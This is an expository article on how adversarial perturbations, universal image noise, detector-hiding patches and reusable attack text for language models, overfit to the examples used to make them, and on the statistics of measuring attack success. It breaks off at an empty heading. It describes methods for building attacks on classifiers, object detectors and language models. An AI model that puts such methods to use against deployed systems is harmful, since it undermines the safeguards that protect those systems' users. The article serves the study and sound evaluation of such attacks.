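# Overfitting of adversarial perturbations to the data used to make them, and its effect on measured attack success

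## Attacks made for one input and attacks meant to be reused

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, made so that the model gives a wrong output. In the standard example, an attacker adds faint noise to a picture of a dog. An image classifier, a neural network that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, then labels it "truck", although a person still sees a dog. A perturbation can also be a printed patch on an object, or text appended to a request to a language model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the altered input an adversarial example and the making of one an evasion attack. It reports that researchers had shown such inputs for spam filters by 2004, and that in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce them for neural networks by numerical optimisation.

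An attacker who wants one noise pattern that works on every picture, or one suffix that works on every request, has to optimise it on a finite set of examples. The result may work better on those examples than on others. This is overfitting, and it means that the success rate measured on those examples overestimates success on new ones. Whether this matters depends on how the attacker intends to use the perturbation.

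### Size limits and access

A successful perturbation means little unless its size is limited, since anyone can make a network misread a picture by painting over it. A digital image stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. A common limit caps the change to any single value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the cap on a scale where full brightness is 1. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a colour value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128. *MoCo-EA* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used that cap on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and half of it on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

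Other limits constrain the perturbation as a whole. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, capped the change to each colour value at 10 in one set of attacks and the perturbation's Euclidean length at 2,000 in another. The average image had a length of about 50,000. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, replaced the hard limit with a search that deducts points from any candidate above a size threshold, which tightens during the run. Success rates are comparable only when the attacks have comparable limits, because a looser limit allows larger perturbations.

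Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each colour value would alter the network's output. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system, though NIST's definition allows them to submit queries and see the confidence scores or labels. Gray-box attacks fall in between. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box" only for perturbations made on one network and then tried on another, which tests transfer between models.

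### One perturbation for one input

A per-input attack starts from a single input $x$ with its correct label $y$. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the classifier $f$ do worst on that input:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that increases as the classifier gives less probability to $y$. The usual white-box method, projected gradient descent, starts with a random perturbation within the size limit. It then repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, bringing the perturbation back within the limit whenever it exceeds it. Kim and colleagues took 40 such steps per image.

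An evolutionary algorithm can do the same without gradients. In *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019) drew a population of random perturbations for one image, scored each by how close it brought the network to a chosen wrong label, kept the better half, and drew the next population from a distribution shifted towards the ones they had kept. The loop ended only when the network returned the chosen label for that image, so the attack succeeded in 100% of cases by design. Luo and colleagues therefore compared their algorithms by how visible the noise was.

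Overfitting does not inflate the success rate of an attack made for one image, because the perturbation is meant to fit that image as closely as possible and only has to fool the network there. When researchers report a per-input success rate over thousands of images, they run the search again for each image. They expect the search procedure to work on the next image, and can discard the perturbation it produced for the last one.

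A perturbation made for one input usually works poorly on others. Kim and colleagues made perturbations on single images, each of which fooled the network on its own image, and then applied them to other images. They succeeded on about 20% of the new images on CIFAR-10, under a cap of 8/255, and on about 1% on ImageNet, under a tighter cap and against a different network. These low rates are not a failure of the original attack, which was meant to work only on the image used to make the perturbation.

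### One perturbation for many inputs

A reusable attack does make that claim. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the universal perturbation for images, one fixed pattern that changes the network's label for most natural images when added to them. Their definition concerns the whole distribution from which images come: the probability that a randomly drawn image changes its label must reach some chosen level. Nobody can optimise over all natural images, so the attacker collects $n$ of them and raises the average loss:

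$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues write the objective in this form, with one $\delta$ for all $n$ inputs, as does *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023). With $n=1$ it reduces to the per-input objective, so in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) varied the number of images from 1 to 256 to move gradually from ordinary perturbations to universal ones. They note that there is no natural cutoff at which a perturbation becomes universal.

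The two scores have similar formulas but behave differently. In the reusable case, the average over $n$ inputs is a substitute for a quantity that the attacker cannot compute. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026), which applies universal perturbations to the decoding of noisy signals, gives both quantities: an expectation over every signal the decoder might receive, and an average over $N$ sampled signals. The attacker increases the average, hoping that this also increases the expectation.

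The same pair can be written for success instead of loss. Let $s(x,\delta)$ equal 1 if the perturbation succeeds on input $x$ and 0 if it fails, and let $\hat\delta$ be the perturbation that the search returns. Success on the attack training set, meaning the $n$ inputs used in the search, and expected success on a new input from the same source are

$$\hat S_n(\hat\delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(x_i,\hat\delta),\qquad S(\hat\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[s(x,\hat\delta)\big],$$

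and the generalisation gap is the difference $\hat S_n(\hat\delta)-S(\hat\delta)$. A perturbation that fools the network on 90% of its training images and on 70% of new ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. Had the attacker fixed the perturbation before collecting the images, the gap would average out to zero. It tends to be positive because the search picked $\hat\delta$ for doing well on those particular images, a form of selection bias. The search also has a good deal of freedom: a perturbation for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size in work on ImageNet, consists of 150,528 adjustable numbers, and Zhang and colleagues fitted theirs to 10,000 images in one setting and to 500 in another.

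Researchers cannot measure expected success directly, so they estimate it on a fresh sample, as Park and colleagues acknowledge of their own figures. The size of that sample limits how small a gap they can detect. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points with 50,000 fresh images and about 6 points with 64. If the fresh images come from a different source, such as another camera or collection, or if the researcher switches to another network, the drop in success combines the effects of overfitting and of that change.

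A gap in average loss is also a poor substitute for a gap in attack success, because the standard loss has no upper bound. In the worst case, a perturbation could push the average towards infinity by making the network extremely wrong about one image without affecting the others. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) points this out and caps the loss that any one image can contribute.

### What counts as success

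Papers on these attacks commonly use three measures. The misclassification rate is the share of perturbed inputs that the model misclassifies. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation, regardless of the correct label. Attack success rate is the broadest term, covering the share of inputs or attack goals for which the attack is judged successful. For classifiers, researchers often compute it only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

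Wang and colleagues report that their perturbation lowered the accuracy of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, from 69.8% to 40.6%. The table shows this result under each measure, assuming that both accuracies are for the same images.

| Measure | With no attack | With the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | 30.2% | 59.4% |
| Fooling rate | 0% | between 29.2% and 89.6% |
| Attack success rate on images the network had right | 0% | between 41.8% and 85.1% |

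The network misclassifies 30.2% of images without an attack, so a perturbation of all zeros would score 30.2% on the first measure and 0% on the other two. The ranges appear because two accuracies are not enough to tell which images changed. At least 29.2% of all images, or 41.8% of those the network had classified correctly, must have gone from right to wrong. The true figure could be much higher if the perturbation also turned some wrong answers into right ones, and the fooling rate would count those corrections as successes.

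A per-input result shows the same effect in the other direction. Kim and colleagues attacked a network trained to resist perturbations and reported success on 40.5% of the 8,703 CIFAR-10 test images that the network had classified correctly. The misclassification rate over all 10,000 test images would be about 48%.

Papers sometimes use the same name for different measures. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) defines the fooling rate as the share of all test images whose prediction changes. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image recognition, defines it as the share of correctly classified images that become wrong, and treats "attack success rate" as a synonym. Neither definition measures how bad the new label is, an omission that *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) criticizes at length. A targeted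 attack, which aims for one particular wrong label, can also succeed by chance. Park and colleagues used ten classes and put chance level at 10%, so a targeted success rate of 10% in their work was no better than chance.

For language models, the "label" is a judgement about a piece of text, and success is usually counted per goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate estimates a probability over a population of goals, and that researchers seldom say which population. A goal may count as met if any one of many attempts works. They calculate that a request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the definition of success must include the number of tries. Unattacked language models also score above zero. In one earlier evaluation that they re-examine,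 between 31% and 52% of 160 supposedly harmful requests succeeded with no attack, depending on the model, and many of the requests turned out to be harmless.

The judge that decides whether each answer counts as a success also makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models with the same true attack success rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge errs towards "success" on one model and towards "failure" on the other, the measured rates can be 60% and 46%. This error is separate from overfitting, and testing on new goals does not remove it.

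### The three data sets an attack needs

Measuring a reusable attack properly requires three separate sets of inputs. The attacker optimises the perturbation on the attack training set, and uses the attack validation set to make choices such as when to stop, which settings to use, or which of several finished perturbations to keep. The attack test set is used only after all of those choices are final, to measure the result reported in the paper. A per-input attack doesn't need this division for the perturbation itself, but a researcher who tunes the attack's settings should still tune them on different images from those used for the final result.

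A dataset's role depends on how the researcher used it, and its official name can mislead. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 "validation" images, named for their use in building classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues optimised their perturbations on 10,000 of the training images and reported fooling rates on the validation images, and Zhang and colleagues followed the same plan nine years later. In such studies, the "ImageNet validation set" usually serves as the attack's test set. A reader who takes "validation" literally will assume that the reported fooling rate guided the optimisation, when it may have played no part. The images do become a validation set for the attack if a researcher compares ten settings on all 50,000 and reports the best result, and the study then has no test set left.

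The naming problem is milder in Kim and colleagues' work. In some experiments, they add "auxiliary" images from a pool kept separate from their training and test splits. The search raises the loss on these images too, so they are part of the attack training set as the term is used here.

Separating the data used to build an attack from the data used to test it is just as necessary for prompts, but the separation is often less visible. Chouldechova and colleagues formally describe one set of requests for building the attack and another for computing its success rate, and they allow the two sets to overlap. When the sets are identical, the reported success rate for a reusable prompt measures only its performance on its training data.

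### Overfitting of the attacked model

The attacked model can also overfit, but this is separate from overfitting of the perturbation. Luo and colleagues compare the two optimisations. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the correct labels, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the noise until the output matches a wrong label. A network can generalise well to new photographs even if a perturbation made against it works only on the 64 photographs used to make it. Similarly, a network's low accuracy on new photographs is not evidence of whether a perturbation has overfitted.

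In the ImageNet design just described, the attack training images come from the data that trained the network, while the attack test images are new to both the network and the perturbation. Networks are generally more accurate and more confident on images they were trained on, which may make the networks harder to fool on them. If so, the measured gap would understate the perturbation's overfitting. Drawing both sets from images the network has never seen avoids this problem.

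## Why the best score found by a search is too high

A search tends to return a perturbation that was lucky on the images used to make it, so the score overstates the true success rate. This excess has three sources. The first is fitting, in which the search adjusts the perturbation until it works on the attack training set. Some adjustments also work on other images and raise the true success rate, while others exploit peculiarities of the training images and raise only the score. The second is picking the highest scorer from several candidates. This changes none of the candidates, but the winner probably owes part of its score to luck. The third is stopping, in which the attacker keeps the highest-scoring version from an optimisation run. The score fluctuates during the run, so its peak includes an upward fluctuation.

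The excess from fitting is hard to calculate in advance because it depends on the network and the images. The excess from picking and stopping is easier to calculate, because both inflate the score even when all candidates are equally good.

### Fifty equally good candidates

Suppose an attacker has 50 candidate perturbations, each of which truly succeeds on 50% of images, and scores them all on the same 64 images. A published genetic algorithm uses the same population and batch sizes. The standard error of each score is

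$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{64}}=0.0625,$$

or 6.25 percentage points. For the moment, treat the 50 errors as independent and roughly normal. The largest of 50 independent normal draws lies on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the winner scores about 50 + 2.25 × 6.25 = 64%. On fresh images it succeeds 50% of the time, like all the others. The 14-point difference is pure selection bias.

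A score of 64% means about 41 successes out of 64 images. A single candidate chosen in advance has a 1.6% chance of doing that well, but there is a 56% chance that at least one of 50 independent candidates will.

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. On 64 images, increasing the number of candidates from 50 to 1,000 raises the winner's average excess from 14 points to 20. With 50 candidates and 10,000 images, the average excess is only 1.1 points.

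Picking the top scorer is still worthwhile when the candidates' true success rates differ. Suppose these rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 6.25 points, the same as the standard error. The top scorer then has an average score of about 70% and a true success rate of about 60%. It is about 10 points better than the average candidate, but its score overstates that improvement by a factor of two.

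### Candidates that succeed on the same images

Candidates from one search are rarely independent, because they often share most of their pattern and so succeed and fail on many of the same images. If the 64 images happen to be easy to fool, all the scores rise together, so picking the highest does not select for that luck. When every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the winner's expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Two candidates that each have a 50% success rate and agree on 87.5% of images have a correlation of 0.75. That correlation halves the excess in the example, so the winner scores about 57%.

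*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) measured this kind of agreement among 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. A standard guarantee that ignores this similarity lets researchers test about 257,000 classifiers on 50,000 images with a 95% probability that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the truth. Accounting for the similarity raised the number of classifiers about fourfold. The same mathematics applies to perturbations because it needs only a yes-or-no outcome for each image, but their degree of agreement may be quite different.

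Correlation between errors matters most when deciding when to stop, since successive versions of a perturbation are often nearly identical. If the attacker scores every version on the same 64 images, the errors are almost the same too, and the highest score is only slightly too high. Using a new batch of 64 images for each version makes the errors independent, even if the perturbation has stopped changing. The highest of 50 batch scores then averages about 64% for a perturbation that truly succeeds on 50% of images.

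### A bound for candidates fixed in advance

The example assumed equal candidates and normal errors. A more general guarantee needs neither assumption, but it does require the attacker to fix the candidates before seeing the images. For one such perturbation and $n$ independently drawn images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the chance that the score $\hat S_n$ exceeds the true success rate $S$ by more than $t$:

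$$\Pr\big(\hat S_n-S>t\big)\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With $K$ candidates, the chance that at least one of them exceeds its true rate by more than $t$ is at most the sum of the separate chances, $K e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability $d$ and solving for $t$ gives the bound. With probability at least $1-d$, no score exceeds its true rate by more than

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/d)}{2n}}.$$

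*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a study of leaderboards in machine-learning competitions, uses the same argument for errors in both directions. For $K=50$ and $d=0.05$, the bound is about 23 points at $n=64$ and 1.9 points at $n=10{,}000$. The 23-point figure is larger than the 14-point average excess because it is a ceiling that holds at least 95% of the time. For the 50 independent candidates in the example, the normal approximation puts the true 95% ceiling at about 19 points, so the bound is about 4 points too high. The bound also holds for correlated candidates, but it can be much too high for them because it counts overlapping chances of error more than once.

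Better statistical methods cannot fully remove the dependence on $K$. Blum and Hardt construct a case in which one candidate is slightly better than the others, which are all equal. They prove that no method of processing the $n$ results can estimate the best candidate's true performance with a typical error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\ln K/n}$.

### When the search reacts to its scores

Optimised attacks violate the assumption that candidates are fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a perturbation chosen independently of the images. The first candidate meets this condition, but if its score influences the choice of the second, the second depends on the images. By the hundredth, the candidates may be closely fitted to those particular images.

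Blum and Hardt show how much repeated submissions can inflate a leaderboard score. In their attack, a contestant who has to guess a list of hidden yes-or-no labels submits many random lists, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each label. The kept lists are, on average, right slightly more often than chance on the scored labels, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Its score exceeds chance by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ scored labels, compared with $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ for the best single list.

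With 64 hidden labels and 500 random lists, the best single list scores about 69% on average, while the majority vote scores about 93%. Both are right half the time on any other labels. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the combined list scored much better than chance on the 4,000 labels that the leaderboard used, but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

The leaderboard attack is a worst case for perturbations, because an attacker cannot set the outcome on each image separately, as one can with a list of guesses, and combining two perturbations does not necessarily combine their successes. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 real submissions to a competition on predicting photo quality. Scores on the public leaderboard were no better than those on the held-out data, even though contestants had reacted to their scores.

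A cruder bound still holds for searches that see only total scores. On $n$ images, a score can take only $n+1$ values, so a search with fixed rules can branch in at most $n+1$ ways after each score, as Mania and colleagues point out. After $k$ rounds, it could have reached roughly $(n+1)^{k-1}$ different candidates, all determined by its rules before it sees any images. Using that number for $K$ makes the earlier bound valid again. For 50 candidates tried one after another on 10,000 images, it gives 15 points instead of 1.9. On 64 images it gives 127 points, which is uninformative because a success rate cannot be wrong by more than 100 points.

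This argument does not cover gradient-based attacks, which get far more information from each image than whether the attack succeeded or failed. For these attacks, the direct approach is to count every perturbation the search could return.

### Why counting fails for image perturbations

Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a perturbation for 224 by 224 colour images can take only two settings, the largest allowed increase and the largest allowed decrease. This is a severe simplification, as a cap of 8/255 permits 17 whole-number changes to a colour value. Even so, there are $2^{150{,}528}$ possible perturbations, and $\ln K$ is about 104,000. At $n=10{,}000$ the bound is

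$$\sqrt{\frac{104{,}338+3}{20{,}000}}\approx 2.28,$$

or 228 points. Statisticians call such a bound vacuous. It would fall below 100 points only with more than 52,000 images, and reaching 10 points would take about 5.2 million, over four times as many as ImageNet has for training.

The table compares the bounds for different counts, all with $d=0.05$.

| Perturbations that the bound must cover | Bound with 64 images | Bound with 10,000 images |
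|---|---|---|
| One, fixed before scoring | 15 points | 1.2 points |
| 50, fixed before scoring | 23 points | 1.9 points |
| 50, each chosen after seeing earlier scores | 127 points | 15 points |
| All two-setting perturbations of a 224 × 224 image | 2,855 points | 228 points |

A vacuous bound is not evidence of severe overfitting. The bound counts each pattern as a separate chance to score well by luck, even if millions of patterns have nearly the same effect on the network. It also counts patterns that no practical search would return. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbations worked well on images they had not used for optimisation.

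A fresh test set is so effective because it is used to score only one candidate, the finished perturbation, as in the first row. This is true however many values the perturbation contains and however the search found it. With 10,000 new images, the chance that the score overstates the true success rate by more than 1.2 percentage points is at most 5%.

### Weighting candidates instead of counting them

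Theorists can tighten the bound by giving likely candidates more weight. Before seeing the images, they assign every possible perturbation a probability $P(\delta)$, called a prior, and then divide the total failure probability $d$ in proportion to it. The derivation otherwise stays the same, and the permitted excess becomes

$$t(\delta)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(\delta)}+\ln\frac{1}{d}}{2n}}.$$

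If each of the $K$ candidates has probability $1/K$, the bound reduces to the counting bound. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a prior in this way and recommends judging in advance which candidates are likely instead of strictly counting them. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to methods that return a probability distribution over candidates.

The benefit is easiest to see for text, where a language model can supply the prior. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) searched for class descriptions that help CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to classify images. These prompts were meant to improve accuracy, not to attack the model, but the search also optimised a short text on a finite set of examples. On CIFAR-10, one set of descriptions had an error rate of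 2.3% on the training images and 2.8% on test images. Counting every possible description guaranteed an error no higher than 12.8%, and weighting the descriptions with a language model lowered that limit to 6.3%.

The task was much harder with only 20 images per class. The search reached a 2.0% error on its training images but 13.8% on test images. The counting bound rose to 167.5%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The weighted bound was 63.4%, which is loose but still informative.

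Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, improved the prior by giving the language model a short description of the task, hate-speech detection, beforehand. With at most a few hundred examples, they obtained an error bound of 46.8% for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2%. A longer prompt optimised only for accuracy did better on its training examples, with an error of 8.7%, but had a test error of 14.1% and a vacuous bound of 163%. The confidence intervals for the two test errors overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the shorter prompt generalises better.

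Attack text may benefit less from such a prior. Madras and colleagues note that researchers detect adversarial attacks using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. A string of odd tokens with a very low probability gets a very loose bound. If all strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 are equally likely, the bound is about 10 points with 10,000 test requests and 105 points with 100.

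For images, a bound of 10 points with 10,000 examples would need a prior that gives the finished perturbation a probability of at least about $e^{-197}$. This means describing the perturbation in at most about 284 bits, using a code fixed in advance. The two-setting perturbation above takes 150,528 bits, about 530 times as many. Real perturbations may be somewhat compressible, but this bound would require compressing them to a few hundred bits.

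### A complexity argument for detector patches

Another approach is to measure how well the available perturbations can fit pure noise. Assign each training image a random sign $\sigma_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and look for the perturbation whose losses match those signs best. The average result over many random assignments is the empirical Rademacher complexity:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{\delta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,\ell(x_i,\delta)\right].$$

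Here $\ell(x_i,\delta)$ is the attacker's loss on image $i$. A value near zero means that no perturbation can follow the random signs closely, which limits overfitting. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, give the standard theorem. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-d$, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

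$$2\hat{\mathfrak R}_n+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/d)}{2n}}.$$

Their own results concern classifiers trained to resist per-input attacks, so they bound overfitting by the defender. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of complexity to a reusable patch that hides pedestrians from an object detector. The detector proposes boxes and gives each one a score for containing an object and a score for that object being a person. For each of the ten most confident proposals, the loss function multiplies the two scores by the box's overlap with the largest person in the image. The loss is the highest of the ten products, and the attacker tries to minimize it.

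Cao and colleagues assume that each of the three factors is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a constant $\alpha$ times the size of a change to the image. If $B$ is the largest change that pasting the patch can make, their result is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n\le\frac{(\alpha_{\text{obj}}+\alpha_{\text{cls}}+\alpha_{\text{IoU}})\,B}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 10}{n}}.$$

They conclude that the complexity "remains well-controlled", but they do not measure the three constants or $B$, or calculate a value for the bound. Only the last term can be calculated from the published settings. Their training images come from the INRIA person dataset. *T-SEA* (2022), the earlier patch attack they build on, gives the size of its training set as 614 images, which makes the last term about 0.087. Doubling this and adding the theorem's second term for $d=0.05$ already gives a permitted excess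 of 0.34, on a loss that runs from 0 to 1, before the unknown constants are included.

Those constants are unlikely to be small, because adversarial examples exist where small changes to an image cause large changes in the output. Suppose a change of length 5, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, can move the object score by 0.5. Then $\alpha_{\text{obj}}$ is at least 0.1. If pasting the patch can change an image by a length of 100, which is possible for a patch covering 5% of a 416 by 416 image, that factor alone adds 0.8 to the permitted excess and makes the bound vacuous. These values are illustrative, but they show that the bound's usefulness depends heavily on the missing measurements.

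The derivation also has gaps. The 300-by-300-pixel patch has 270,000 adjustable values, but the bound does not include that number. Lipschitz continuity alone does not justify leaving it out, because the usual argument for such functions adds a factor of about the square root of the number of values, here around 520. The derivation also understates the effect of taking the maximum over ten proposals. The $\sqrt{2\ln 10/n}$ term is appropriate for choosing one of ten families of functions for the whole dataset, but the loss can take its maximum from a different proposal on every image. The standard bound for that operation adds the ten complexities together.

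Testing a finished patch directly requires none of these assumptions. If the patch is fixed before testing and the 288 images in the INRIA test set are independent draws from the source of interest, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the measured score overstates the patch's average score on that source by at most about 7 percentage points.

Cao and colleagues also present their analysis as support for the patch's success on unseen detectors and datasets. The theorem covers only the same detector and new images from the same source, so the evidence for transfer comes entirely from their experiments. For example, they optimised a patch against one detector, YOLO v2, and tested it against another, Faster R-CNN, on eight other datasets. At least one person went undetected in 47.5% of images on average, compared with 26.0% for the T-SEA patch.

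*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) addresses the same limitation in PAC-Bayes theory. The standard theorem requires training and test cases to come from one distribution, but an attack optimised on some models and used against a different one violates that requirement. A bound for transfer therefore needs an extra term for the difference between the models, and more training images cannot remove that term.

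## Evolutionary attacks and the images they are scored on

An evolutionary algorithm builds new candidate perturbations from the highest-scoring ones. It doesn't use gradients, so it suits black-box attacks. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, survey its use against image classifiers, language models and AI agents. The search is guided only by scores, so if a candidate scores well because of a quirk of the images in the batch, the algorithm breeds from it just as it would from a candidate that works on images in general.

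The genetic algorithm that Wang and colleagues published in January 2026 evolves one noise pattern for all ImageNet photographs. It targets GoogLeNet and uses 50 candidates, batches of 64 images and 64 generations.

### From one generation to the next

A candidate's score on a batch $B$ has two parts:

$$\hat S_B(\delta)=S(\delta)+b_B(\delta).$$

$S(\delta)$ is the true success rate on new images, and $b_B(\delta)$ is the candidate's advantage or disadvantage on this batch. If the batch never changes, $b_B(\delta)$ is as constant as $S(\delta)$, so the same perturbation gets the same score every time. Offspring that copy its pattern also inherit some of its advantage. A new batch gives every candidate a new value of $b_B$.

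The first population is random. Each candidate is a list of 150,528 numbers, most of them zero, and Wang and colleagues draw the rest from a narrow range around zero. If one candidate does better than another on the batch at this point, that is due only to chance.

The algorithm then calculates each candidate's fitness:

$$\text{fitness}=\Gamma(\delta)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \|\delta\|-\epsilon\big).$$

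$\Gamma$ is the share of the batch that the network misclassifies. The second term penalizes the perturbation's size, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how steep the penalty is. The limit $\epsilon$ on the perturbation's Euclidean length falls from 85 to 35 during the run. In a batch of 64, each image accounts for 1.6 percentage points of $\Gamma$.

Tournament selection chooses each parent by drawing a few candidates at random and taking the fittest. If two candidates are equally good and their scores are independent, the winner's score is on average 3.5 points too high. With four such candidates, it is 6.4 points too high. As with picking the best of 50, part of the improvement in each round is real and part is specific to the batch.

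Crossover creates a child by taking each value from one of two parents with equal probability. Values that the parents share pass to the child unchanged. As the population becomes more uniform, these shared values increasingly include ones that helped only on the current batch.

Mutation gives some of the children new random values in 0.5% of positions, or about 750 numbers. Wang and colleagues tried changing more, but this often destroyed patterns that already worked. A mutation that causes one borderline image to be mislabelled adds 1.6 points to the score, even if it has no average effect on other images, so the next tournament favours it. Over many generations on a fixed batch, a search can accumulate many of these small gains. A "pixel cleaning" step then sets some values to zero to shrink the perturbation, which removes both useful values and those that helped only by chance.

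The children then replace the old population. Dong and colleagues describe a more general scheme that selects the next generation from both parents and children, so a parent can remain if its score is good enough.

Finally, a stopping rule ends the run. Wang and colleagues list three: a maximum number of generations, a change in misclassification below some threshold, and a target misclassification rate. A target is risky when the batch keeps changing, because an unusually easy batch can end the run before the perturbation's true success rate reaches the target. A perturbation that truly succeeds on 50% of images has a 5% chance of reaching 60% on any one batch of 64, but a 57% chance of doing so at least once in 16 batches.

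### Elitism and old scores

Many genetic algorithms copy the best candidate, or the best few, unchanged into the next generation. This practice, called elitism, ensures that the search never loses its best result. On a fixed batch, scoring an elite candidate again would give the same result. When the batch changes, the score can change too, so it matters whether the algorithm scores the candidate again.

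A candidate with a true success rate of 50% might score 64% on its first batch, about what the best of 50 equally good candidates would get. If it keeps that score, a challenger with a true rate of 55% has only about a 6% chance of beating it on a new batch of 64 images, compared with about 70% if both are scored on the new batch. Kept scores also rise through luck, since only a higher score can replace the old one. Over 64 generations of 50 equally good candidates with independent scores, the highest score would average about 72%.

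Wang and colleagues built their attack with PyGAD, a Python library for genetic algorithms. According to PyGAD's *Fitness Calculation and Performance*, the library by default keeps the best candidate in each generation and reuses its old score without calling the fitness function again, and users should turn this off for problems where the same candidate can get different scores. The stopping rules in PyGAD's *Controlling Generations* include reaching a target score and having the score stay the same for several generations, and an outdated score can trigger either rule.

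Wang and colleagues dropped elitism, the practice of keeping the best candidate from each generation, because of the size of the perturbation. When they used it, a random pattern from the first generation remained the best candidate for the rest of the run. This pattern had a large Euclidean norm, which the fitness function penalises. As they explain it, pixel cleaning and mutation never changed the pattern, while its children became less effective through cleaning and shrank more slowly than the size limit.

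That explanation is incomplete if the algorithm scored the old candidate again each time. The candidate's length was probably near 110, where the run plotted by Wang and colleagues starts. It would have been 25 units over the limit at the start and 75 units over at the end, so its fitness should have fallen steadily while its children became smaller. A stored score would explain the deadlock much better, because the candidate would have kept its penalty from the loosest limit. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues do not state their PyGAD version or say whether the library reused the score.

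The final version kept neither elites nor parents, so every candidate has to be scored again in each generation. This solved the size problem and also prevents a candidate from surviving because of a lucky score on an earlier batch.

Scoring survivors again does not always help the search itself. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) distinguishes single evaluation, where a candidate keeps its first score, from re-evaluation, and notes that it was unclear whether re-evaluation justified the extra computation. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that some simple search algorithms are much more robust to noise if they never re-evaluate. Re-evaluation can give a good parent an unlucky score, so that a worse child replaces it. This happens often near the optimum, where worse children are common.

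The proof assumes that when the algorithm accepts a candidate with too high a score, another candidate whose true success rate matches that score is close enough for the search to find soon. This may not hold for adversarial perturbations, since one that scored 64% by luck may have no neighbour with a true success rate of 64%. The result also concerns how quickly a search finds a good solution. Even where ignoring the noise speeds up the search, the stored score is still a poor estimate of success on new images.

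Other evolutionary methods can give a lucky candidate even more influence. *ColorFD* (2026), a black-box patch attack on object detectors for aerial and satellite images, uses differential evolution, which builds new candidates from differences between existing ones:

$$v_i=x_{r1}+F\,(x_{\text{best}}-x_i)+F\,(x_{r2}-x_{r3}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the current candidate, $x_{r1}$, $x_{r2}$ and $x_{r3}$ are others drawn at random, and $F$ sets the step size. The formula for every new candidate includes $x_{\text{best}}$, the best candidate in the population. If $x_{\text{best}}$ ranks first because of luck on a batch, the whole population still moves towards it.

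### How often to change the images

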